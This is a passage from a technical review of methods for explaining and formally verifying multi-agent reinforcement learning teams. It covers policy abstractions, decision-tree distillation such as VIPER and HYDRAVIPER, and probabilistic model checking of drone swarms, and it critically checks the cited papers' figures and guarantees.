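The calculation gives the most probable path only if the probabilities in step 3 include the team's choice of action. The 2022 paper does not say whether they do, and the 2023 paper defines a transition's probability as the probability of the next state given the action. Under that definition, if the team takes a joint action only once in a thousand visits to a state, but the action always leads to the same next state, that transition has probability 1 and length 0. The "most probable" path could therefore consist of joint actions the team rarely takes.

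Even the true most probable path can be rare. If each of its seven transitions has a probability of 0.8, the team follows the whole path in about one run in five. For five robots the path has 24 states, and with the same probability per transition the team follows it in about one run in 170. The paper reports the lengths of the paths but not their probabilities.

The chart may not show the most common order of tasks either. Suppose one path that starts with the fire has a probability of 0.2, and five that start with the victim have a probability of 0.1 each. The chart will start with the fire, although the team is more likely to start with the victim.

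The biggest limitation for an inspector is that step 4 requires the path to end in a goal state, so the chart always shows a success. A team that gets stuck in four runs out of ten can have the same chart as a team that never gets stuck.

### How large the abstraction gets

The abstract states and their transitions form an abstraction, a smaller model of the team's behaviour. Boggess and colleagues built abstractions for rescue robots, for warehouse robots that deliver goods, and for foragers that collect food on a grid:

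| Domain | Agents | Abstract states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 8 | 62 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 387 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 |
| Foraging | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 355 |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | 5,841 |

They write that the abstraction unsurprisingly "grows exponentially with the number of agents". If so, each added agent should multiply the number of states by about the same factor. The foraging figures fit this reasonably well, with a factor of about 1.7 per agent between two and four agents and about 2 between four and nine. The rescue figures do not fit, because the fourth robot multiplies the number of states by almost twelve, while the fifth adds only 15 percent and the number of transitions falls slightly. In the warehouse, the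 factor drops from 1.4 per robot to 1.14. At the initial rate, the abstraction for nineteen robots would have had about 2,900 states instead of 114.

Three team sizes per domain are too few to establish a law of growth. The researchers also stopped after at most 10,000 steps, so if each step yields one transition, no team could produce more than 10,000 different transitions. The number of possible abstract states grows exponentially with team size, but the number that a team visits in a recording of limited length cannot keep growing that fast.

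The 2023 paper by Boggess and colleagues has a second set of counts, based on features that record only which tasks each agent has completed. Larger teams in the same domain have more tasks. Teams of three, four and five rescue robots had 28, 163 and 445 states. Among the foragers, the number fell from 211 states for four agents to 152 for five. The researchers suggest this was because the larger team repeated the same routes more often. In a game where some agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for the others, teams of five, seven and nine agents had 87, 85 and 132 states.

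The four warehouse robots in this experiment had 1,089 states, nearly ten times as many as the nineteen robots had in the earlier one. Evidently, the choice of features and tasks can affect the number of states more than the number of agents does.

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), the single-agent work from which the 2022 method derives, tested much larger worlds. Its agent makes a product from components, each of which is present or absent, and the program picks the important features automatically. As the number of states rose from 32 to 1,073,741,824, the number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of components. However, the number of recorded transitions grew exponentially with the number of components, because it was always half the number of non-terminal states. Half of all states in this domain are terminal,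 so the largest worlds needed about 268 million transitions.

### What a "sound" abstraction can miss

Boggess and colleagues call their abstraction "sound" because every transition in it with a nonzero probability corresponds to at least one recorded step. It may still lack any number of real transitions.

In program verification, "sound" usually means almost the opposite. A sound abstraction covers everything a program can do, so a fault absent from the abstraction is also absent from the program. An inspector who assumes this meaning could see no deadlock in a "sound" abstraction of a team and wrongly conclude that the team cannot deadlock.

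The nine foragers made 5,841 different transitions in at most 10,000 steps. At least 1,682 of these transitions must have occurred exactly once, since otherwise the total would exceed 10,000 steps. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next step is a new transition roughly equals the share of steps whose transition occurred only once, which here is at least about 17 percent. The estimate is rough because successive steps are not independent, but it suggests that the recording was far from complete.

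Rare events, such as the deadlock at the workbench, are the least likely to appear.

The summary also loses some information that the recording contains. Suppose a robot jams whenever its battery is low, but none of the summary's features describes the battery. The abstraction merges the states with full and low batteries, so the jam looks like a random event with a small probability. The user has to suspect that the battery matters before the summary can show it.

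### Answers to "when", "why not" and "what"

A chart of one path cannot explain a particular decision, so the 2022 method also generates answers to three types of question. To do this, Boggess and colleagues adapted a technique that Hayes and Shah developed in 2017 for single robots.

For a question such as "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the program sorts the abstract states into targets, in which the team sometimes takes this action, and non-targets, in which it never did so in the recording. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then looks for a shortest formula that separates the targets from the non-targets. Here is a small example with two targets and two non-targets:

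| Aerial robot detects victim | First ground robot detects victim | Second ground robot detects fire | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |

The targets differ only in the third feature, so the algorithm drops it. It keeps the other two because dropping either would let a non-target satisfy the formula. The answer is that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it and the first ground robot both detect the victim.

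With all eighteen features, the answer was much stranger, and it left out the need for a partner. It said that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot detects at most one of the fire and the obstacle. The formula has to separate only the 63 recorded states, and the other 262,081 combinations seem to put no constraint on it. A coincidence in the recording can therefore become a condition in the answer.

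A relevancy filter solves this problem. For each task, someone who knows the domain specifies which robots, features and joint actions matter. For the rescue, these are all three robots, the two features about the victim, and the joint actions in which the aerial robot and a ground robot rescue together. That leaves six yes-or-no variables instead of eighteen. A condition can require each variable to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so the number of possible conditions drops from 3^18, about 387 million, to 3^6 = 729.

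For three rescue robots, the filter cut the time to answer a "when" query from 72 milliseconds to 1.2. Without the filter, "when" and "why not" queries did not finish within the one-hour limit for four and five rescue robots, nine foragers and nineteen warehouse robots. With it, the slowest answer took 3.9 seconds.

But the filter also builds assumptions about correct behaviour into the answer. If the aerial robot sometimes tries to rescue the victim alone, that joint action is not on the list, so the program treats any state where only this happens as a non-target. The answer then describes when the robots rescue properly and omits the failed attempts, which an inspector would most want to know about.

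To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the one state that the user asks about with the states in which the team does take the action. A typical answer is that two robots don't remove the obstacle because neither of them detects it. This is a difference between recorded states and may not be the cause, since the policy might still choose another action if that one feature changed.

"What" questions need no formula. The program collects the actions that a robot takes in matching states, and this took at most 25 milliseconds even without the filter. For the aerial robot next to the victim, the unfiltered answer is that it can rescue, move or wait, and the filtered answer is that it is "most likely to rescue the victim". However, the program counts only actions that the designer has marked as relevant, so if waiting is not marked, it can give the same filtered answer for a robot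 that usually waits.

### Questions about the order of tasks

In their 2023 paper, Boggess and colleagues addressed questions about whole sequences, such as why two robots don't remove the obstacle before one of them fights the fire alone. The user specifies only the tasks, robots and order, and anything else may happen in between. The program translates the request into a temporal logic formula stating that the first task eventually happens and the second eventually happens after it. A model checker, which searches a model exhaustively, then looks for a path through the abstraction that satisfies the formula.

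If the program finds none, the recording may have been too short. The program therefore returns to the abstract states that best fit the request so far, giving priority to those with few samples, and lets the team continue from there. In the experiments it did this ten times, for at most 50 steps each time. If the request still fails, the program finds the first task that goes wrong, explains what is missing, repairs the request and repeats the process until nothing fails.

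For example, a user asks for robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, robot 1 to rescue the victim, and then robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. The program reports that the robots must fight the fire before they remove the obstacle. It moves the firefighting task to the front and then finds that robot 1 also needs robot 3's help with the rescue. Confirming a feasible request took between 0.8 and 24 seconds. Explaining an infeasible one took between 2 seconds and about two minutes, and the slowest case involved nine agents on pressure plates.

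Boggess and colleagues call an explanation "correct" if it identifies the causes of one or more failures in the request, and "complete" if it does so for all of them. They also state a proposition with two parts, neither of which follows from the method: if the program answers "yes", the policy can carry out the request, and if it doesn't, the explanation is correct and complete.

The proof of the first half argues that every step of the path corresponds to a recorded step, so the team must be able to follow the whole path. But the steps may come from different runs. Suppose the team has two habits:

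- fire, then obstacle, then robots 1 and 3 rescue the victim;
- obstacle, then fire, then robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim.

If the same robots handle the fire and the obstacle each time, the two runs reach the same abstract state after two tasks, because the features don't record the order. The program labels each state with the task just completed, so this state needs both labels. The abstraction then also contains the path "fire, then obstacle, then robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim", which the team may never follow. With only one label, the program would omit an order that the team uses.

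The assumption is that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, not on how the team got there. Topin and Veloso stated this assumption and measured the error it causes when a program predicts several steps ahead. The predicted actions were consistently correct in worlds without chance, but in worlds with chance, accuracy declined steadily the further ahead the program predicted.

The main text is more cautious than the proposition about the second half. Boggess and colleagues conclude there only that a request is infeasible "with high probability", provided that the extra runs are numerous and long enough. They do not calculate whether ten runs of 50 steps are enough. The word "must" in the explanations has the same weakness. If the team has always fought the fire first, the program reports that it must do so, even if the team could have moved the obstacle first.

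### Teams without a shared clock

The first two methods describe the team by its joint states, but in a decentralized team each agent records only its own observations and rewards. The order of different agents' tasks may also be unknown. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that combining these records carelessly can give an incomplete description of the team or one that includes behaviours that do not exist.

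For these teams, Boggess and colleagues use Hasse diagrams, which show only the order that the records support. They released the method in November 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026. Suppose three robots report the following tasks:

- Robot 1: fire, obstacle
- Robot 2: obstacle, victim
- Robot 3: stairs, victim

The program draws a node for the start and one for each task, labelled with the robots that completed it. It adds an arrow from the start to each robot's first task and from each task to the same robot's next one. Robots 1 and 2 removed the obstacle together, so the fire came before the victim even though no robot did both. Finally, the program deletes redundant arrows, such as the one from the start to the obstacle, which the route through the fire already implies. The stairs have no arrow to or from the fire or the obstacle, so robot 3 may have checked them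 before, between or after those two tasks.

In this method, a diagram is "correct" if no path through it contradicts the order in which any agent completed its tasks, and "complete" if every agent's full sequence of tasks appears along some path. Boggess and colleagues prove both properties, but only for the diagram of a single run. An arrow from the fire to the obstacle shows that the fire came first in that run, but the order may differ in other runs.

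The researchers compare these diagrams with an adapted single-agent method that draws a separate graph for each agent. For nine agents and seven tasks, they report an average of 8 nodes for the Hasse diagrams and 534 for the separate graphs. The first figure is the average size of a diagram of one run, while the second pools the task sequences from 100 runs. Each Hasse diagram has one node for every task and one for the start, so any team that completes seven tasks gets eight nodes, however chaotic its behaviour is.

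Those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Showing all of them would take 800 nodes, which is more than 534. Unlike the separate graphs, the diagrams show which agents worked together and how their tasks depend on each other. But the comparison does not show that eight nodes can represent the team's behaviour over many runs.

Boggess and colleagues suggest describing likely future behaviour by simulating many runs and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. This team has no most frequent diagram, because each occurred once. The researchers also point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, which they take as a sign of regular structure. This is weak evidence, because "fire, obstacle, victim" and "victim, obstacle, fire" have the same number of arrows but describe opposite orders.

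The method also answers questions. If the records don't show whether a task came before the one in question, the method describes that task as one that "may" be needed. This reflects the records more accurately than listing only certainties, but the answer can contain little definite information. For four warehouse robots with nineteen tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones.

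Some of the answers the program reports as certain are doubtful too. To answer "What do the agents do after this task?", it collects every task that comes directly after that one in any of the diagrams and reports them all as certain. It makes no distinction between a task that followed in one run out of a hundred and one that followed every time.

### Policy graphs and action sequences

Boggess and colleagues do not test whether their abstractions would behave like the original teams, but research on policy graphs includes such a test. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these graphs also come from recorded interactions and describe states by predicates.

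Domenech i Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, applied policy graphs to pairs of cooks in the game Overcooked. Ten features gave 5 × 5 × 4 × 6^6 × 8 = 37,324,800 possible abstract states. The researchers recorded 1,500 games in each of five kitchens, then replaced the original agent with one that followed the resulting graph. When a state was missing from the graph, the new agent used a recorded state that differed in one feature, or acted at random if there was none.

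Agents that drew their actions from the recorded frequencies performed much like the originals. Agents that always took the most frequent action outscored the originals in two kitchens and failed in a third. They were inaccurate summaries in all three, because a summary that plays better than the original also misdescribes it. In a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the graph did well only when it included a feature for the partner's position. A user who describes each agent only by its own situation could therefore miss what makes the team work.

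Another limitation of policy graphs is that their usual answers concern only immediate results, as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) note in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. They add goals that the user suspects the agent has, and calculate how well the recorded behaviour fits them.

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2023) discard the states and condense the actions in *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They recorded 1,100 StarCraft battles between two groups of four identical units. They condensed one 30-step victory into eight intervals, in which the team moves into position and then attacks the four enemies one after another in a fixed order.

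That summary is easy to follow, but it loses some of the detail in the 120 individual actions. In one interval, two units mainly moved north and two moved south, but the final version does not show which units went which way. In another, one unit attacked a different enemy from the other three, and the summary lists only the majority's target. It also omits the units' positions and health, so it does not explain the order of attack. Wai and colleagues leave this context to future work.

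## Experiments that replace networks with decision trees and check them

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the nearest target within three cells?", and each sequence of answers ends at a leaf that specifies an action. Unlike a policy graph, it has an action for every state, including those missing from the recording. A tree that imitates a network well can replace it, and a program can check the tree far more easily than the network.

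Some researchers let the tree control the agent, so anything they prove about the tree holds for the system in use. Others keep the network in control and study the tree as a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Their proofs apply to the network only as far as the two behave alike. Researchers usually measure this by fidelity, the share of tested states in which both pick the same action.

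### How a tree learns from a network

The simplest method records the network's decisions and fits a tree to them with a standard algorithm such as CART. CART finds the test that best separates the recorded actions, splits the records by the result, and repeats this on each part until the tree reaches a set depth.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how the tree's errors can compound. Suppose the tree errs with probability ε in the states that the network visits. One error can take it to a state the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow and may err again at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can be as high as T²ε. With a 1 percent error rate and 25 steps, that is 6.25 errors, compared with 0.25 if errors did not lead to further errors.

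Their remedy, DAgger, runs the tree and records the action the network would take in the states the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the training data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. The data then include the states that the tree's own errors lead to.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which also takes into account that some errors do more harm than others. It gives a state more weight in training if the worst action there is much worse than the network's choice. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but a tree that made a simulated two-legged animal run had 9,757 and still scored slightly below the network.

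Bastani and colleagues also show how misleading fidelity to the network can be. In their example, a corridor has a prize worth 30 behind a side door near its left end and a prize worth 29.5 at its right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A tree that always walks left copies every decision except the turn through the door and gets nothing, while a tree that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere and gets 29.5.

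Fidelity also depends on which states the test includes. In *ReShap* (2026), some networks repeated a single action throughout their recorded runs of Atari games, so each of their trees has only one leaf. Such a tree matches every recorded decision, but the recording doesn't show what the network would do in other states.

Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and their results show the difference between using a tree to replace a network and using it as a surrogate to inspect one. A program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and misses the ball. The network did not have this fault. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. This is a complete success if the tree plays the game in place of the network.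 But if the tree is used to inspect the network, the fault was a false alarm, and the proof does not show that the network is safe, since it might have faults of its own.

### Several trees at once

Errors compound across a team as well as over time. If each of five trees picks its network's action 97.9 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five do so in 0.979⁵, or about 90 percent, of steps. In the other 10 percent, at least one tree picks a different action from its network, which may lead the team into states that the trees' training examples don't cover.

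*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to train trees for a team. IVIPER applies VIPER to one agent at a time while networks control the others, so each tree learns to work with partners it will not have once every agent uses a tree. The researchers say this is fine if only one agent needs a tree or if the agents do not need to coordinate.

MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and collects its training data from runs in which every agent uses a tree. Before it adds a test to one tree, it predicts what each agent's finished tree will do in each recorded situation. It discards the situations in which it expects two or more trees to choose the wrong action, because a small tree can hold only a few tests and a correct action may help little if the other agents choose wrongly.

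The difference is large in a game where two defenders must cover two targets against an adversary that tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. With trees of at most four levels, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 76 to 79 percent of games, depending on the adversary, compared with 32 to 34 percent for IVIPER's and 79 to 93 percent for the original networks. This may be because MAVIPER's two trees mostly test the defenders' positions relative to different targets, whereas both of IVIPER's concentrate on the real one. Yet when one defender used an IVIPER tree of up to six levels and the other kept its network, they retained at least three quarters of the networks' performance, so testing the trees one at a time would have missed most of the problem.

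MAVIPER is slow because it repeatedly predicts the behaviour of unfinished trees. To speed this up, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) developed HYDRAVIPER in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*. It coordinates the agents through their training data instead of through the trees. All the agents in a team share one set of training situations, each weighted by how much the team would lose if it took its worst joint action instead of the networks' choice. Each tree then learns separately from this set. HYDRAVIPER also devotes more of its simulated runs to the later, better trees and to the most promising candidates for the final team.

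The experiments covered two games, one with three agents who must spread out over three targets and one with the two defenders, and two simulated road corridors in Germany, where each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection. All trees had at most four levels. Lower numbers are better except in the defenders' row:

| Task | Networks | Plain imitation | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
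|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets (penalty) | 122.7 | 221.2 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Two defenders (reward) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Cologne, 3 intersections (queue) | 18.9 | 137.7 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 intersections (queue) | 23.0 | 169.4 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

Training took the following numbers of minutes:

| Task | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
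| Three targets | 41 | 353 | 3 |
| Two defenders | 34 | 196 | 20 |
| Cologne | 564 | 625 | 228 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,262 | 872 | 187 |

Trees trained by plain imitation produced queues about seven times as long as the networks did. Compounding errors would be expected to lengthen the queues, but these trees also lacked VIPER's weighting, so the comparison does not separate the two causes. MAVIPER had the longest queues of the three more elaborate methods, despite being designed for coordination. Its margins of error overlap with IVIPER's, so the order of those two is uncertain.

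In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees clearly outperformed the networks, so, like the policy graphs that outscored the original cooks, they are not faithful copies.

How IVIPER's defenders compare with MAVIPER's also depends on the measure. By reward they look almost as good, with overlapping margins, but they succeed less than half as often. Milani and colleagues point out that the reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays, so weak defenders can earn as much as strong ones if they face a different opponent.

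Exponential growth also affects HYDRAVIPER's training, because the program has to try every joint action to find the team's worst one. The seven intersections in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions. Chen and colleagues split the road into two groups of neighbouring intersections, with 72 and 27 joint actions, which left 99 to try. This cut the training time by a fifth without lengthening the queues. They believe this team of seven is the largest team of coordinated agents to which anyone had applied interpretable methods of this kind.

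A tree with four levels has at most 15 tests, so all seven trees have at most 105, which a person could read in a few minutes. But each tree has up to 16 leaves, so the team has up to 16⁷, or about 268 million, combinations of leaves. Both groups of researchers measured only performance, and neither used a program to check what their teams might do in all of these cases.

### Calculating the probability of failure

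Such a check often has to account for chance. Once the policy is fixed, the agents have no choices left, and the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an event in this chain, such as the agents ever colliding.

Suppose that at each step a searching drone finds its target with probability 0.30, crashes with probability 0.01 and otherwise keeps searching. The probability p that it ever crashes satisfies

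p = 0.01 + 0.69p,

so p = 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2 percent. A model checker sets up an equation like this for every state and solves them all together. Unlike a set of test runs, the calculation includes even the rarest sequences of events, provided that the model contains them.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's game to teach the method. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A small version of the game has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. The user describes the rules, and the program builds the states, solves the equations and can report how it reached the answer.

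An inspector can check the networks without replacing them with a tree if the chain of states their joint policy can reach is small enough to build. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, builds this chain from the initial state. At each state, the program runs the network of the agent whose turn it is and adds only the states that can follow its action. For three agents that collect coins on a four-by-four grid, this gave about 200 states, and the program took 47 seconds to find a 36 percent chance of a collision. *COOL-MC* (2026), which describes the tool Gross used, notes that the resulting chain "fully characterizes the observable behavior of the policy".

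The size of the chain limits what can be checked. Gross also tested two networks that fight a Pokémon battle. From a late position with 20 hit points and one healing item left, the chain had 6,720 states and the check took under seven minutes. A check of the whole battle was still running after 24 hours.

### Drones that send messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses trees to check a larger team. Three, five or seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets. At each step a drone can stay or move in one of four directions, and it sends one of 128 messages to every drone within eight cells. A run ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured all three targets. The trees are surrogates for the drones' networks, which still control the drones.

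Each network receives 14 numbers, such as the drone's position and velocity. Trees trained on these numbers matched only 78.2 percent of the networks' decisions, so the researchers designed 50 features by hand. For five drones, features about space raised the fidelity, or share of matching decisions, to 89.4 percent, features about messages to 94.7 percent, and features about the task to 97.9 percent. For seven drones, the fidelity was 96.8 percent. Anyone checking a team with a different task would have to design new features.

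The trees have up to 15 levels and about 1,800 tests per drone. Farooq and Iqbal trained them by plain imitation on 100,000 recorded decisions, without DAgger's extra rounds. Fidelity depended on the form of the messages. It was only 86.3 and 84.7 percent for two other kinds of network, which exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of choosing from 128 messages.

A program then translates each tree into the language of PRISM, a model checker. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the translation uses only whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". To allow for the tree's errors, the PRISM model usually takes the action at the leaf but sometimes takes a random one. The probability of a random action depends on how mixed the network's decisions were among the test cases that reached that leaf. With 20,000 test cases and about 1,800 leaves,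 each estimate uses only eleven cases on average.

The researchers checked 18 properties for the team of five drones, and the model met 16. They also simulated the original networks to test some of the results. These are the five safety properties:

| Property, over a whole run | Required | Checked model | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
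| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| All drones always stay connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |

There is some reason to doubt the count of 16. One of the properties is that every run eventually ends, which is certain because the rules stop each run after 200 steps. The results for two others seem to contradict each other. One requires the model to capture at least three targets in 70 percent of runs, and Farooq and Iqbal count it as met. The other requires it to capture all targets within 200 steps in 50 percent of runs, and it fails with 43.8 percent. There are only three targets and no run lasts longer than 200 steps, so these look like the same event.

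The requirements are also questionable. Farooq and Iqbal trace the 1 percent limit to a 1983 circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration on the role of pilots in avoiding collisions, and describe it as a limit on loss of separation. But they apply it to collisions and allow 5 percent for loss of separation. The model loses separation in 2.8 percent of runs, so it would exceed the 1 percent limit as they describe it.

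### From five drones to ten pairs

A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check two drones at a time. A collision always involves a pair in the same cell. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Five drones form ten pairs, so if each pair collides in 0.03 percent of runs, the team has a collision in at most 0.3 percent of them.

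The union bound holds even if the pairs are not independent. But the sum is an upper bound only if the probability for each pair is right, and a pair's behaviour depends on the messages and movements of the other drones. The researchers replace those drones with a statistical model based on 1,000 recorded runs. The model distinguishes 48 situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance. Exact factoring on a coordination graph doesn't need such estimates.

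For three drones, the full joint model was small enough to check. It gave a collision probability of 0.10 percent, while the sum over pairs gave 0.12 percent. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41 percent, compared with 0.38 percent in simulation. The method gave good estimates where the researchers could test it.

A larger team could also fail the check even if it were safe, because the check adds up the risk for every pair of drones, and N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. At 0.03 percent per pair, the sum reaches 1.08 percent for nine drones and 1.35 percent for ten. Farooq and Iqbal describe the second figure as "approaching" the 1 percent limit, but it exceeds that limit.

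Other failures cannot be checked one pair at a time. Whether all the drones stay connected depends on the entire team. The robots at the circular workbench are deadlocked only when every one of them is waiting, so checking two neighbours would not reveal the problem. The paper explains how to add up collisions but gives no comparable method for connectivity or deadlock, the two safety properties for which it also reports no simulation.

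*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) goes further and defines a violation by a cooperative team as a violation by at least one of its members. A program can then check the agents separately and in parallel, but the definition would not cover the deadlock at the workbench. The survey lists as an open question when checks of single agents are enough to guarantee the safety of a team.

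### Three calculations that do not support the guarantee

Farooq and Iqbal offer a general bound on how much less safe a network can be than its tree. If the two start in the same state and face the same random events, they visit the same states until they first disagree, so the network can cause an accident that the tree avoids only if they disagree at some step. If they disagree with probability ε at each step, the probability that they disagree at least once in H steps is at most H · ε. The network's probability of an accident is therefore at most the tree's plus H · ε.

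With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1 percent, H · ε is 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any collision rate, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The 4.2 is still meaningful as the average number of times a drone's tree and network disagree in a run of 200 steps. A bound for a team of five should also allow for a disagreement by any of the drones, which raises 4.2 to 21. Even for one drone, a collision bound of 1 percent would require trees that disagree with their networks in only about one decision in 29,000, compared with one in 48 for these trees.

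The second calculation concerns the statistical model of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal assume that this model adds an error of at most 0.08 percentage points to each pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so they calculate a worst case of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. They conclude that the total stays "well below the 1% safety threshold", but 1.68 points is already above it. Adding the estimate of 0.41 percent brings the worst case to 2.09 percent. For five drones, the worst case is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 percent, which also exceeds the threshold.

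The 0.08 figure is doubtful. It is how much the team's collision probability changed when the researchers used half as many recorded runs. Because it already refers to the whole team, multiplying it by the number of pairs may greatly exaggerate the error. But a change observed in one such test is not an upper limit on the error. The calculation neither shows that the team is unsafe nor supports the claim that it is safe.

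Farooq and Iqbal also fit formulas to the cost of the check. They give the time in minutes as about 3.8 · N^2.9 and report an almost perfect fit, but the formula is far from their own measurements:

| Drones | Time by the formula | Time measured | States | Memory for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92 min | 18 min | 142,000 | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 404 min | 52 min | 1.28 million | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 1,073 min | 226 min | 9.87 million | 12.4 GB |

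The exponent is roughly right for the increase from three drones to seven, so perhaps only the factor of 3.8 is wrong. The formula for the number of states, however, predicts growth as N^3.7, which would be a factor of 23 between three drones and seven. The number actually rises by a factor of 70, or nearly three for each added drone, which looks exponential.

The last column is more worrying, because the memory for one pair model roughly doubles with each added drone. If the pair models did not depend on the size of the team, this memory would stay the same. The exponential growth that the pairs were meant to remove seems to remain within each pair model. At this rate, nine drones would need about 50 GB, more than the 32 GB in the researchers' computer.

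The state counts are also surprisingly low. Two drones on 400 cells have 160,000 combinations of starting positions, and the model is supposed to record velocities, messages, captured targets and the time as well. Yet the table lists only 142,000 states for three drones. Either the program merges states in a way the paper doesn't mention, or the model is less detailed than the paper's description of it.

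### What the simulations add

The best evidence that the drones are safe comes from simulations of the original networks. The drones collided in 0.2 percent of 10,000 runs, or about 20. If the true rate were 1 percent, they would have collided in about 100. The researchers compared the networks with the checked model on six properties, and the networks did better on all of them. On the three safety properties, the difference was at most 0.6 percentage points.

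Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences lie within their 95 percent margins of error. By their own figures, all three lie slightly outside: 0.1 points with a margin of 0.09, 0.3 with 0.26, and 0.6 with 0.29. So the differences are probably real, but they are small and on the safe side. The gap is wider for cooperation. The networks captured all targets in 48.2 percent of runs and the model in 43.8 percent. (Elsewhere the paper puts the networks' success rate at 73.8 percent, without explaining the difference.)

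Of the disagreements between the trees and networks, 68 percent occur where a drone has at least three others within range of its messages. Only 7 percent occur within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why the collision rates are so close. Fidelity alone could not have predicted the similar collision rates, because the same 2.1 percent disagreement rate would be much more dangerous if the disagreements were concentrated near other drones.

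But if the simulations are what connects the trees to the networks, the trees add very little to an estimate of how often drones collide, because 10,000 runs of the networks measure that more directly. The model could help with events too rare to simulate, but nobody can compare it with the networks in those cases, where a few unusual decisions might matter most.

The simulations and the check also both assume that the drones start at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary may behave differently. They suggest rerunning the check with the same trees but other starting positions. However, the trees and the statistical model of the neighbours both come from runs with random starts, so they may be less accurate for other starting positions.

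To get firmer guarantees, the researchers propose replacing each estimated probability with a range. They expect this to raise the bound on collisions from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, which is still under the limit. The ranges would account for the uncertainty about the neighbours but not for the differences between the trees and the networks.

### Can anyone read 1,800 tests?

You can easily find out why a drone's tree chose an action by following at most 15 tests from the top to a leaf, whereas a network has no comparable path to follow. But the five drones' trees contain about 9,000 tests in total, which would take two and a half hours to read at one test per second. There are also 1,801⁵, or about 2 × 10^16, possible combinations of one leaf from each tree.

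Smaller trees are less accurate. Trees with ten levels matched 91.2 percent of the networks' decisions, and trees with twenty levels and about 4,200 tests matched 98.3 percent. The four-level trees of Chen and colleagues are readable and control traffic well, but they don't need to copy the networks exactly.

Farooq and Iqbal reply that the full tree is a "verifiable artifact", meant for a program to check rather than a person to read. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. This is a sensible split, since an auditor reading a subtree could see which distances and messages come before a risky move, and might notice a test that makes no sense.

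Such a subtree is less than 1 percent of one drone's tree, though, and someone has to decide which leaves are risky before the auditor sees any of them. It also covers only one drone, and whether the move ends in a collision depends on the leaf that the other drone has reached in its own tree.

Pruning is another way to get a readable tree, but it can change the policy. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to three levels but measures fidelity on the full trees, so the reported score is not for the tree the reader sees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shows the tree being shortened from its complex form to its smallest. Each shorter version can choose different actions from the one before, so an inspector who relies on it would need to measure its fidelity and repeat the safety check.

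## Experiments that trace an outcome to one agent

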